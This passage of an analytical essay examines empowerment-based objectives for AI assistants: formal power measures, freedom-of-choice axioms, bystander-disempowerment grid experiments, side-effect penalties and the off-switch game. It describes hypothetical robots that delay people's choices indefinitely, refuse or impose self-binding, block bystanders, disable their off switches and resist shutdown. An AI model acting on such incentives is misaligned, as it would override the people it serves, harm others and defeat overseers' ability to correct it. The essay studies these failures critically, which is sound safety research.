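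Cannell accepts that such an AI would never want a person to give up, and counts this in its favour. Cannell imagines Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray causes a benign tumour in his brain. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and even now he would probably accept a cure if one existed. Cannell concludes that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, so empowerment passes an important test.

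This is a good argument about Bob. Much suicidal feeling comes from suffering that other people can relieve, and in those cases the person would, on reflection, want to hold out for relief. But the options measure isn't based on this reasoning. It scores death 0 whether the person has a treatable illness or has made a settled decision at the end of an incurable one. Another commenter points out that several countries permit euthanasia in some circumstances. Even someone who opposes those laws can see that the measure leaves out everything the two sides disagree about.

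### Whether a longer horizon is enough

Cannell also replies that the lander game is too short, so hovering maximises only near-term empowerment. If fuel were limited, a crash meant death, and a safe landing led to years of further life on a mission, then an AI that looked far enough ahead would land.

Suppose hovering gives the pilot 3 bits per step, fuel runs out after ten steps, and life on the ground gives 1 bit per step indefinitely. The table compares three plans at two discount rates.

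| Plan | Total at γ = 0.5 | Total at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Land at once | 4.0 | 102 |
| Hover until the fuel runs out, then crash | 6.0 | 29 |
| Hover for ten steps, then land | 6.0 | 119 |

Cannell is right that a longer horizon rules out the crash. The copilot barely distinguishes crashing from landing at γ = 0.5 but distinguishes them sharply at γ = 0.99. But the copilot with the longer horizon still hovers until the last moment, even if the pilot wants to land now. It would land at once only if being on the ground offered at least as many options per step as hovering.

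The reply therefore works for commitments that lead to more options later, such as training for a profession, but not for commitments that people value in themselves. Suppose the person values being in the right room at r per step, and the robot receives this reward plus w times the person's options in bits. Letting the person in at once then scores higher than delaying forever only if r is greater than 3w. The discount rate cancels out of the comparison, so changing the horizon can't make up for a wrong estimate of how much the person wants the room.

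Cannell answers a related complaint by arguing that many apparent sacrifices of options are exchanges. Someone who spends money on an evening with friends, for example, gives up financial power and gains social power. Cannell concedes that an expensive meal eaten alone at home does sacrifice long-term options for short-term pleasure, and that an AI could allow for this only by learning people's short-term values. But learning those values wouldn't cover a wish for a child or for one particular room, because such wishes aren't short-term.

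### Whether options have value in themselves

Economists and philosophers were arguing about how to score a set of options long before anyone proposed building the score into a machine. They call such a set a menu. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, laid down three axioms for ranking menus by the freedom they offer:

- Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
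- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they rank.

Together, these harmless-sounding axioms imply that one menu offers at least as much freedom as another exactly when it has at least as many options. For example, room one alone ties with room three alone, so adding room two to both makes {one, two} tie with {three, two}. Room two alone also ties with room four alone, so adding room three to both makes {two, three} tie with {four, three}. So {one, two} ties with {three, four}, although they share no rooms. By the same steps, all menus of equal size tie, and the second axiom then ranks larger menus above smaller ones.

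Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". Empowerment ranks menus in the same way when every action has one certain outcome.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the result mainly to the first axiom. Weakening the other two still leaves only rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. Under the first axiom, a person forced into a job they love is as free as a person forced into a job they hate. Foster argues that this may be reasonable if nothing is known about the options, but not if the person has preferences that one could consult.

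The economist Amartya Sen objected that freedom depends on the value of the options as well as their number. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, quotes Sen's example of someone who can already have a good car and is then also offered a similar one with a defective gearbox. The person has one more option but can't do better than before.

Gustafsson goes further and argues that freedom of choice has no value in itself. The argument compares buying insurance, going without it, and getting it for free. Everyone should prefer free insurance, but reasonable people can disagree about the other two.

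1. Adding the two worse possibilities to free insurance doesn't improve anyone's freedom of choice, so free insurance alone is as good in this respect as the menu of all three.
2. The menu of all three is at least as good as the menu of buying or going without, because it only adds something.
3. The menu of buying or going without is better than being forced to buy, if choice has value in itself.
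4. So being forced to take free insurance offers better freedom of choice than being forced to buy it. But neither offers any choice, so neither can be better in this respect.

One could reject the first step. Gustafsson discusses the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that even clearly worse options add value because turning them down exercises agency. That would give the unchosen rooms some value, but only if the person gets to turn them down. A robot that blocks every door also prevents this, so neither side of the dispute over intrinsic value supports endless delay.

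### Keeping options open for a reason

If options matter for what they lead to, we need to know when keeping them open helps. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Someone who already knows what they want should value a menu only for its best item. Kreps allowed two menus together to be worth more than either alone, and proved that people with such preferences behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. A menu's value is then the value of its best item under each taste the person might turn out to have, averaged over those tastes. POWER has the same structure, with reward functions in place of tastes.

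On this account, waiting is worthwhile only while the person may learn something. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance they will want room one for good and a 20% chance they will want room two, and they will find out which at the next step. The right room is worth 1 per step and the wrong one 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering room one now is worth 7.2 on average, and waiting one step is worth 8.1. They should wait unless they are at least 90% sure which room they will want. Once they know, each further step of waiting reduces the remaining value by a tenth.

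Kreps's theory therefore justifies a robot that asks someone to sleep on a decision, but not one that keeps them in the corridor after they have decided. Foster notes that counting options can reappear as a special case when the person is equally likely to have any possible ranking of the options. A robot that still counts all eight rooms equally after the person has repeatedly asked for room five delays them because it is ignoring evidence of what they want.

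Taking the person's wishes at face value is also a problem, because wishes can adapt to a loss of options. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) describes Bob, who wants to be a doctor until a new government bans medical education, and who then comes to prefer farming. A measure based on Bob's current preferences may imply that he is as free as before. An assistant using that measure would have no reason to help reopen the medical schools, and it might even prefer to change Bob's mind. Costella thinks a freedom ranking can still use people's own preferences if it is based on whether each option would let them express what they care about. But an assistant would need to know a lot about a person to apply that test.

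People sometimes want fewer options. A protester may chain themselves to a tree, and someone trying to stop gambling may ask a casino to turn them away. This is *self-binding*, and it doesn't fit Kreps's original theory, in which a larger menu is never worse. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the theory to people who sometimes prefer commitment.

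A robot that maximised the person's empowerment or POWER would refuse to help with self-binding, since removing a room lowers both scores. A robot that maximised their goal-attainment power would sometimes help. The person in the earlier example goes into room one half the time out of habit, whatever they want. Locking that room would let them reach the other seven for certain and raise their goal-attainment power from 1.46 to 2.81 bits, so the robot would lock it if asked. Unfortunately, it would also lock it without being asked, even if that was the room they nearly always wanted.

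### Asking twice and offering less

Goal-attainment power eases the problem of delay because a goal the robot will never allow counts as one the person can't attain. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their robot may ask a person to confirm an order, particularly an irreversible one, but must eventually obey.

Their Proposition 8 works out how often it asks. A person wants the robot to do A or B, and at each step gives the wrong answer with probability ε. The robot acts only after hearing the same order k times in a row, and starts again if the answers conflict. The chance of k correct answers is p = (1 − ε)^k, and the chance that a round ends in conflict is q = 1 − p − ε^k. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is

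C = γ_h^k × p / (1 − γ_h^k × q)

With ε at 10% and γ_h at 0.99, C is 0.891 if the robot obeys the first order, 0.964 if it waits for a second and 0.958 if it waits for a third. The robot therefore asks for confirmation once. This makes it less likely to act on a slip, and waiting for a third order would lower C more through delay than it would raise it by preventing mistakes.

The best number of orders to ask for can fall as the person makes more mistakes. It is three at an error rate of 30% but falls back to two at 48%, because someone who makes that many mistakes often contradicts a correct order by accident.

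The proposition does not fully support the promise that the robot will obey, because it assumes a perfectly impatient robot that counts only the person's power at the moment it chooses its rule. A robot with a discount rate of 0.9 that added up goal-attainment power over time would make the person in the corridor wait until the 23rd try. After one step, the same calculation would favour restarting the wait. Unless something binds the robot to its original timetable, it may never obey.

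The wait also depends on whether the robot counts the steps after the choice. Under Heitzig and Potham's own formula, with its parameters for inequality and risk set to 1, the robot would let the person in immediately if its model of the world ended when they entered a room. If the model continued past that point, the robot would make them wait 30 steps. Long-term planning, which Cannell recommends as a remedy for hovering, therefore causes delay here.

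Proposition 7 concerns the number of options. Foster credits the economist Walter Bossert with the objection that counting options assumes nobody ever picks one by accident. Heitzig and Potham allow for such mistakes, and under their rule for the best number of options, the robot offers eight to the error-prone person described earlier.

Offering fewer options avoids overwhelming people, but it can also keep them from getting what they want. If there are 16 rooms and all are open, this person reaches the one they want 37.5% of the time. If the robot keeps only eight open without knowing which room they want, that room is open half the time. They reach it 56% of the time when it is open, so their overall chance is 28%. The robot still prefers to keep only eight open, because ζ = 2 favours a few reliable goals over many unreliable ones. It could avoid the loss by showing eight rooms and opening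 any other on request.

### Two kinds of lock-in

Someone who can never commit to a choice is locked in, because they can change their mind at any time but none of their decisions takes effect. An assistant that discourages irreversible choices can cause this even as it appears to protect against lock-in in the usual sense, an arrangement that nobody can undo. The first kind of lock-in, being unable to commit, affects people one at a time. The person blocked from a room knows about it and can complain, and a designer can adjust the assistant's discount rate or make it obey a confirmed order.

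A second kind can arise even if every assistant lets people act on their choices immediately. If all the assistants in a society use one definition of options, they favour the laws, schools and technologies that score well under it. To write that definition, someone has to decide which goals to list, how finely to divide them, and how much reliability matters. These decisions commit even a goal-agnostic assistant to a view of what counts as an option, though it takes no position on which option a person should choose.

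People may later want a different definition. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, describes a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu to group similar options together and count the groups. Suppose a society offers eight occupations, and people come to see seven of them as much the same. They would happily give up six of those seven for one of a new kind. The number of groups would rise from two to three, or from 1 bit to 1.58. Assistants that still count occupations would measure a fall from eight to three, or from 3 bits to 1.58. They would then have a reason to oppose both the reform and any change to their own definition that made the reform more likely.

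Asking people to confirm the order doesn't solve this, because they meant to give it and the dispute is over how to score the outcome. A designer could add "people replace the definition" to the list of goals. If people could combine it with every other goal, it would double the list and be worth 1 bit. The assistants would weigh that bit against the 1.42 bits they expect people to lose by going through with the reform. As with the pause button, they would be most willing to leave people this option when they were unlikely to use it.

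## Raising one person's options at another's expense

An assistant that serves one person usually works among others. With a third party included, the formula that covers both objectives becomes

U(s) = w_R × O_R(s) + w_H × O_H(s) + w_B × O_B(s)

R is the robot, H is the user it serves, and B is a *bystander*, someone the robot affects but whose options are not part of its objective. A power-seeker weights the options of R, H and B by (1, 0, 0) and an empowering assistant by (0, 1, 0), so both give the bystander zero weight. If the robot frees the user by pushing a cabinet away from a door, the robot's score is the same whether the cabinet ends up against a colleague's door or somewhere harmless.

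Assistants already in use affect third parties too. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language-model assistants that were designed around one user but came to involve other people. Some of these assistants exposed stored data to people who shared them, and some allowed sensitive inferences about people who had never used them.

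### When help becomes disempowerment

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, define the harm by comparing two policies. J_B(π) is the bystander's empowerment, added up over time with later steps discounted, when the assistant follows policy π. The assistant disempowers the bystander relative to a reference policy π_ref if

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π) > 0

Their Theorem 4.3 gives a condition under which this happens. It relies on *local trade-off actions*. Compared with something else the assistant could do in the same state, such an action raises the user's empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, counting later effects. Let η be how much more often, in total, the assistant takes these actions than the reference policy does. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two policies.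 If

η × δ_B > ε

then D_B is positive. For example, if the assistant makes two more such trades than the reference policy, each costs the bystander at least 1 bit, and its other conduct gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least half a bit.

The theorem is almost true by definition, since someone whose losses exceed their gains ends up worse off. The user's gain, δ_U, isn't part of the condition and only explains why an assistant might make the trade. We can therefore use the theorem to recognize such trades, but not to tell how often an empowering assistant makes them. The argument about AI power-seeking has the same gap, since nobody has proved in general that an agent's gain is other people's loss.

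Yang and colleagues single out bottlenecks as a likely place for these trade-offs. If the assistant closes a passage, the bystander can no longer reach some places. The closure is a local trade-off if it also lowers the bystander's empowerment and raises the user's.

### Boxes in a hallway

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid to find out how often assistants disempower bystanders. It is a set of small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. In their first experiments, they drew four layouts by hand and trained assistants on four measures of the user's options: an estimate of empowerment, the variance of the user's final position, the number of places the user could reach, and the entropy of those places. The assistant disempowered the bystander in every layout with every measure.

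In one of these layouts, the user starts trapped in a corner. The assistant frees them by pushing a box to the right, which seals the hallway that the bystander needs. Both people can stand on the goal square at once and each gets a separate reward, so they aren't competing. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. It could also have pulled the box back later, but its objective didn't reward doing so.

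In this case, the assistant can help the user without harming the bystander. It is indifferent between a harmless way of helping and a harmful one, so even a tiny positive weight on the bystander's options would make it choose the harmless one. A larger weight is necessary only where helping the user reduces the bystander's options.

The current version of the paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, replaces the hand-drawn layouts with a larger test on 5 × 5 grids. Yang and colleagues compared an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment with one that used goal inference, on 100 layouts in each of four conditions.

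| Assistant | Share of layouts in which it disempowered the bystander, lowest to highest condition |
|---|---|
| Maximises the user's empowerment | 27% to 56% |
| Infers the user's goal | 49% to 96% |

An assistant can therefore harm bystanders whether it tries to increase the user's options or pursues a particular goal. Neither assistant had any reason to protect the bystander, and the one that pursued a particular goal generally did more damage. A plausible reason is that an assistant that clears space in all directions for the user will often clear some for the bystander too, while one that knows the user's destination needs to clear only one route.

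Giving the assistant the power to freeze the bystander raised the harm under goal inference but not under empowerment maximisation. This makes sense because an assistant that has inferred the user's goal gains by freezing anyone who might reach a narrow passage first. The empowerment estimate largely leaves out this advantage because it covers only three steps and assumes that everyone else moves at random. By that estimate, a frozen bystander obstructs the user about as much as a moving one. This doesn't make empowerment maximisers safe with such a power. In one of the hand-drawn layouts, the assistant learned to freeze the bystander more and more often during training, although its only reward was the user's empowerment.

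Bystanders lost options in two ways. In *blocking*, the assistant put a box or itself in the bystander's way. In *neglect*, it concentrated on the user and never gave the bystander help they would have received under the reference policy.

Neglect counts as disempowerment because the reference policy is an assistant that moves at random. A random assistant sometimes knocks a box out of the bystander's way by accident, so a purposeful assistant that never does this leaves the bystander worse off by comparison. If the reference were an assistant that stood still, blocking would still count but neglect would not. The percentages therefore combine taking something away from a person with failing to help them, though many people would judge the two differently. A random assistant also blocks people by accident, so in some layouts the comparison understates the harm.

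The layouts also make harm more likely than in an average room. The program that generates them surrounds the user with boxes and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the user has much to gain and the bystander has much to lose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that disempowerment needs a bottleneck and doesn't occur in every arrangement. Both people are simulated and follow shortest paths to their goals. Real people could complain, push the box back or ask the assistant to move.

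The estimate also covers only three steps. Like the variance substitute, it misses options that take several deliberate steps, so an assistant might cut off a distant exit without changing either person's score.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is to give the bystander's options a positive weight. In their *joint empowerment* trial, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 versions of the hallway layout, varying where the key and the goal were. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't push the box across it.

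The joint assistant learned to raise the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the other 48%. But the user collected significantly less reward than with an assistant devoted to them alone, while the bystander collected significantly more.

The 106 layouts provide less evidence than 106 different problems would. The walls, boxes and starting positions were the same every time, and the assistant couldn't see anyone's goal. It therefore faced nearly the same problem in each layout and, unsurprisingly, kept finding the same solution. The trial is good evidence that a joint objective prevents this particular blockage, but weaker evidence about how much users lose through such protection elsewhere.

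An earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), described extensions that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The full paper adds that the user gets a lower reward as a result. Whether that is a defect depends on what the assistant is for. Yang and colleagues suggest that accepting the lower reward may better reflect society's values, but they leave the question open. They also quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and researches assistive robots, as saying that patients won't regularly use a device unless it makes their caregiver's life much easier. A robot that ignores everyone but its user may therefore serve that user poorly too.

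Joint empowerment gets harder with more people. The assistant has to know what each bystander can do, and with nine bystanders the user's empowerment is only one of ten equally weighted terms. A plain sum also guarantees no one a minimum, since it rises whenever one person loses their last bit of empowerment and somebody else gains more than a bit.

### A total that favours the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham designed a different total to prevent such trades. If I_h(s) is the goal-attainment power of person h in bits, the power of everyone together is

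P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I_h(s))

The sum runs over all the people, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula resists inequality. With ξ = 1 it has a simpler form. Let X_h be 2 to the power I_h, which is roughly the number of goals person h can attain. Then

P = −log₂(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)

A person with few options contributes a large fraction, which dominates the sum. If two people have 3 bits each, P is 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the bits still add up to 6, but P falls to 0.91.

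As with individual power, the formula follows from axioms. Several of them together require P to depend on a sum with one term per person, each given by the same function of that person's power. Delay invariance, which is also required of individual power, limits the terms to three forms: X_h raised to a positive exponent, the logarithm of X_h, or minus X_h raised to a negative exponent.

The logarithm would give a plain sum of bits, like the total in the joint empowerment trial. Heitzig and Potham rule it out with an axiom of *inequality aversion*, which requires the total to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their ranking. A plain sum stays the same after such a transfer, and a sum of terms with positive exponents can rise when the powerful gain at the expense of the weak, so only the third kind of term remains. They reach the same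 result with an alternative axiom, *limited trade-off*, under which no gain for one person can make up for certain losses to another who started out equally powerful.

### What nobody can trade away

Corollary 4.1 shows how far this protection goes. Suppose some people have 1 bit each, which is a choice between two goals. Reducing one person to 0 bits can't be made up for by raising k of the others to any level of power, as long as

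k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, k is 1. If two people have two options each, they contribute ½ + ½ = 1 to the sum. If one of them is left with a single option, that person alone contributes 1, and the other still contributes a positive amount, however powerful they become. The sum rises above 1, so P falls.

The protection can fail when two people benefit. If three people have two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5. If one drops to a single option and the other two rise to five each, the sum is 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4. The robot prefers a lower sum, so it prefers this change. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 because no gain by any other single person can then make up for the loss of someone's last binary choice. That is true, but a robot that affects many people will often be able to benefit two of them.

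A higher ξ protects against larger groups. With ξ = 3 the limit is seven other people, and protecting one person against eight billion takes a ξ of about 33. But such a high value has strange effects in small groups. In a village where one person has two options and 99 have four each, a robot with ξ = 33 would choose to give the first person a billionth of a bit over giving the other 99 unlimited options. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it with the idea that every individual has some minimal rights.

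People with more than two options have less protection. With ξ = 1, the robot will take one option from someone who has many if it can give two to someone equally powerful, or five to someone with twice as many options.

The corollary also covers only a single moment, whereas the robot adds up its score over time. Suppose two people have two options each. The first drops to one option for a single step and then recovers, while the second has four options from the start of that step onward. With the parameters for inequality and risk at 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, three steps of the second person's gain outweigh the first person's loss. The robot would therefore briefly leave one person with no choice to give another a lasting benefit.

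### Dividing six units between two people

The robot may also have to divide a fixed stock of resources between people. Heitzig and Potham show that the split it chooses depends on how resources turn into power. Suppose it has six units to divide between two people, and m units give a person f(m) bits of power. The table gives P for an equal split and for giving everything to one person.

| What m units provide | ξ | P, three units each | P, all six to one person |
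|---|---|---|---|
| Keys to m rooms, with the corridor as one more option: log₂(m + 1) bits | 1 | 1.00 | −0.19 |
| m independent yes-or-no choices: m bits | 1 | 2.00 | −0.02 |
| Training that pays off late: m²/12 bits | 1 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| The same training | 2 | 0.50 | −0.02 |

Each additional key adds less power than the one before, and the robot divides the keys equally. It also divides the yes-or-no choices equally, although a plain sum of bits would be 6 whether or not it did.

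Training reverses the result. Splitting six years of training equally gives each person only 0.75 bits, while training one person for all six gives them 3 bits and leaves the other with none, so the robot prefers to train one person fully. In general, it can prefer concentration when f curves upwards so steeply that 2^(−ξ × f(m)) is no longer a convex function of m. Raising ξ to 2 restores the equal split here, but no value of ξ would do so if a half-trained person had no power, because an equal split would then leave both people with none.

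Concentrating resources can be reasonable. A village may be better off with one doctor than with two people who each completed half a medical degree. But the formula doesn't require the doctor to treat anyone. Unless the robot's model predicts that the second person will benefit, the robot has only chosen who gets the power. If the two people are equally placed, the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

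### Who is on the list

The total, P, depends on which people the robot includes. With ξ = 1, P is 3 bits for one person with eight rooms, 2 bits for two such people and 1 bit for four. Each added person lowers P unless their power is infinite. This does no harm if the list of people is fixed, but a robot that could influence who is on it would score higher with fewer people.

The robot's incentives around death and birth then depend on who is on the list, and anyone left off is again a bystander whose options don't count. If a dead person stays on the list with 0 bits, they contribute 1 to the sum, as much as eight living people with eight rooms each, so the robot has a strong reason to prevent deaths. If the dead are removed, a death can raise P. The robot has a reason to encourage births if the list includes people who might be born, and to discourage them if people are added only at birth.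 Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with identifying who counts as human, but they don't propose a solution.

Equal weights are also open to dispute. The formula treats people with equal power alike, which is different from giving them equal resources. Suppose one person has a disability and needs two units of resources for each bit, while another needs one. With six units and ξ = 1, the robot gives the disabled person about 3.3 units and the other about 2.7. The disabled person gets more units but still ends up with fewer bits, about 1.7 against 2.7. Some people will think this compensates too little. Others will object that the formula ignores who earned the resources or who owns the robot.

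### What people can do together and to each other

A total built from individual scores can miss the power of groups. Suppose two neighbours can move a piano into any of eight rooms, but only if both push towards the same one. To score one neighbour, Heitzig and Potham average the other's behaviour over all their possible goals. If those goals are the eight rooms, the other neighbour pushes the right way one time in eight. With ζ = 2, each neighbour scores log₂(8 × (1/8)²) = −3 bits. If they can agree on a room, they score +3 bits as a pair.

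An assistant that used the individual scores would assign little value to helping people organise, and little loss to dividing them, unless its model of their behaviour included their ability to agree. Heitzig and Potham mention scoring every group by the goals it can attain collectively instead, but they don't develop the idea. The number of groups doubles with each additional person, so an assistant serving 30 people would have over a billion groups to score.

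People can also have power over one another. Heitzig and Potham leave this for future research, but one of their examples involves it. They think money may turn into bits of power at a constant rate, because a person can pay others to choose in that person's favour. Part of the payer's power is then control over what other people do.

Stavrianos's proof in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* implies that when people's goals are directly opposed and nobody makes exploitable mistakes, an assistant can't raise one person's power without lowering someone else's. Who loses then depends on how the assistant adds up people's power. Stavrianos suspects that if everyone has the same rewards, they can all have their maximum power at once.

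Aversion to inequality can lead the robot to give one person control over another. Suppose Ann can enter two rooms, Ben can enter eight, and the robot could give Ann a bolt that locks Ben in. The bolt adds "Ben is locked in" to the goals Ann can attain, raising the number from two to three. The robot treats these three goals as equally likely, so in its model Ben can reach whichever room he wants with probability 2/3. With ζ = 2, his effective number of goals falls from 8 to 3.6. P still rises from 0.68 to 0.70, because Ann started with so few goals.

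A robot that looked further ahead would also count the time Ben spent locked in, and would probably keep the bolt. But if its model predicts that Ann would almost never use the bolt, Ben's score hardly falls, even though he now has a reason to do whatever Ann tells him.

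## Which safeguards work for both objectives

Researchers designed most safeguards against power-seeking for an agent with an ordinary task, such as fetching a book. A power-seeker is rewarded for its own options and an empowering assistant for a person's, so the two can respond to the same safeguard in opposite ways.

### Penalties for changing what is attainable

An agent that gets a reward only for crossing a room may break a vase on the way, because nobody thought to mention vases. Instead of listing everything breakable, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise the agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The designer supplies some extra reward functions, numbered i. Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under function i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands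 for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, and λ scales the penalty. If the Q_i values sum to 40 when the agent does nothing, and an action lowers their sum by 10 without raising any of them, the penalty is λ/4. The extra rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues used 30 by default and found that five were enough, presumably because a crate stuck in a corner makes many different goals harder to achieve.

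Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a similar penalty based on places instead of rewards. The reachability of state y from state x is γ^N, where N is the number of steps the fastest route takes, averaged if the outcome is uncertain. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b:

d(s, b) = average over all states y of max( reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0 )

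This formula counts only losses, whereas Turner and colleagues count changes in either direction. Designers can use either rule with either measure.

Turner and colleagues tried several versions in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a vase it had just rescued back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

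| Agent | Tests it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| Penalty for any change, compared with doing nothing for one step | None |
| The same, but only for decreases | Off switch |
| Penalty for any change, compared with the starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| Penalty for any change, compared with never having acted | Vase |
| Relative reachability, compared with never having acted | Off switch, vase |

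The off-switch result explains why the penalty covers increases in what the agent can attain. If the agent will be switched off unless it acts, disabling the switch raises what it can attain above the baseline, so a penalty for decreases alone wouldn't apply. The agent also has to compare futures more than one step ahead. With γ at 0.996, comparing only the next step gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch early, because the agent could still disable it a step later. Comparing disabling the switch with being switched off gives a penalty of 250.

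In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the method to more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, but says the method does not reliably prevent power-seeking. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds that designers have no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee of how often the agent will break a safety rule.

Choosing λ is especially hard when the robot seeks power. Suppose a tool permanently adds 1 bit to the robot's options, and the penalty is λ times the change in bits compared with doing nothing for one step. The robot is penalized once but rewarded for the extra bit at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, those rewards total 99, so the robot takes the tool unless λ is above 99. If the penalty instead compares the present with a world in which the robot never acted, it recurs at every step, and any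 λ above 1 is enough to deter the robot. But that baseline also led the agent to put the vase back on the belt.

Whether the penalty suits an empowering assistant depends on whose abilities it measures. Heitzig and Potham note that both methods measure what is attainable from the agent's point of view, not what people can do. In the corridor, unlocking every door would leave the robot's own options unchanged, while handing over the key would reduce them. A penalty for any change in those options therefore encourages the robot to keep the key.

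Measuring the person's options doesn't help if the robot is still penalized for any change to them. The penalty is then the same for unlocking six doors as for locking six, so a large enough penalty would make the robot keep the doors locked and leave the person with two rooms.

A penalty that applies only to decreases still lets the assistant help, and it adds something to the assistant's objective if it applies to each option separately. Suppose the robot could rebuild the corridor so that the person gains access to rooms three to eight but loses access to rooms one and two. The number of rooms the person can enter would rise from two to six, so an assistant that only counts rooms would rebuild the corridor. If the assistant also loses λ points for each room the person can no longer enter, it leaves the corridor alone whenever λ is above 2.

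The same penalty could protect bystanders. In the hallway that Yang and colleagues studied, an assistant penalised for a bystander's losses would free the user by stepping aside instead of sealing the hallway with a box. This penalty only discourages the assistant from blocking the bystander, whereas joint empowerment also rewards it for helping.

But a penalty for decreases brings back the off-switch failure. In the earlier destroy-button example, the person can attain 100 goals while the robot is active and 90 once it is gone. If the robot will be destroyed unless it acts, disabling the button raises the total. Even if each lost goal is penalized separately, the person loses only one, the goal of destroying the robot, and gains ten.

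A designer could instead penalise decreases in each person's options and increases in the robot's own. The robot would then incur no penalty for handing over the key, but it would incur one for collecting tools or disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues tested a penalty for decreases alone but not one for increases alone.

The choice of baseline also affects whether the assistant lets people commit to a decision. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot in a sushi restaurant that takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would make the starting state unreachable. An assistant that compared a person's options with their starting level would have a similar reason to keep them out of a room they could never leave. Comparing the assistant's action at each step with doing nothing avoids this, because the person would have entered the room without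 the assistant's involvement.

### Capping the robot's own options

A simpler rule is to raise the person's options as far as possible while keeping the robot's own options below a limit. With a limit of four rooms, the robot in the corridor has to hand over the key, because unlocking every door would still leave it with access to eight rooms.

The person loses nothing from the limit here because they can use the key as well as the robot can. They lose more when the robot helps by obeying. If a robot can do 64 things on request, limiting its own empowerment to 3 bits halves the maximum empowerment it can give the person. The loss also varies from person to person. In the version of the corridor where doors lock themselves again, someone who fails 20% of the time loses only 0.23 bits if the limit forces a robot that fails 10% of the time to give them the key. Someone who can't turn a key at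 all would drop from 2.78 bits to 1. A single limit for every robot therefore takes the most empowerment from the people who depend on robots most. A robot that plans for its own failure adjusts better, because it weighs the risk of keeping the key against what the person would lose if it gave the key up.

The limit also depends on a measure that can be arbitrary. Turner and colleagues object to minimising an agent's empowerment, an older idea for reducing side effects, because the result depends too much on how the designer defines an action. If "unlock a door and walk in" is one action, the robot can enter eight rooms in one step. If it is two actions, the robot can enter only two. A limit of four rooms per step would therefore forbid the robot under the first definition and allow it under the second.

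A power-seeker would collect options up to the limit and then protect them. It has no options when it is off, so it resists shutdown whether its limit is 8 or 64, although a lower limit leaves it fewer ways to resist. The assistant has reason to resist shutdown because people can do less without it, and a limit weakens that reason by making the assistant less useful. A limit therefore works against hoarding for both objectives but gives neither robot a reason to accept being turned off.

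### Uncertainty about what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for them to let it continue or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 75% chance of being worth 4 to the person and a 25% chance of being worth −6. Acting immediately is worth 1.5 on average, and being switched off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, which is worth 3 on average. The robot gains by leaving the off switch alone because it learns from the person's decision what the person wants.

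Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 3 − 4.5e, so the robot waits only if e is below one third. If the robot later learns enough to put the chance of a bad plan at 2%, it waits only if e is below about 3%. A robot that is certain of the person's wishes gains nothing by waiting for anyone and loses by waiting for someone who makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, with an imperfectly rational person, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

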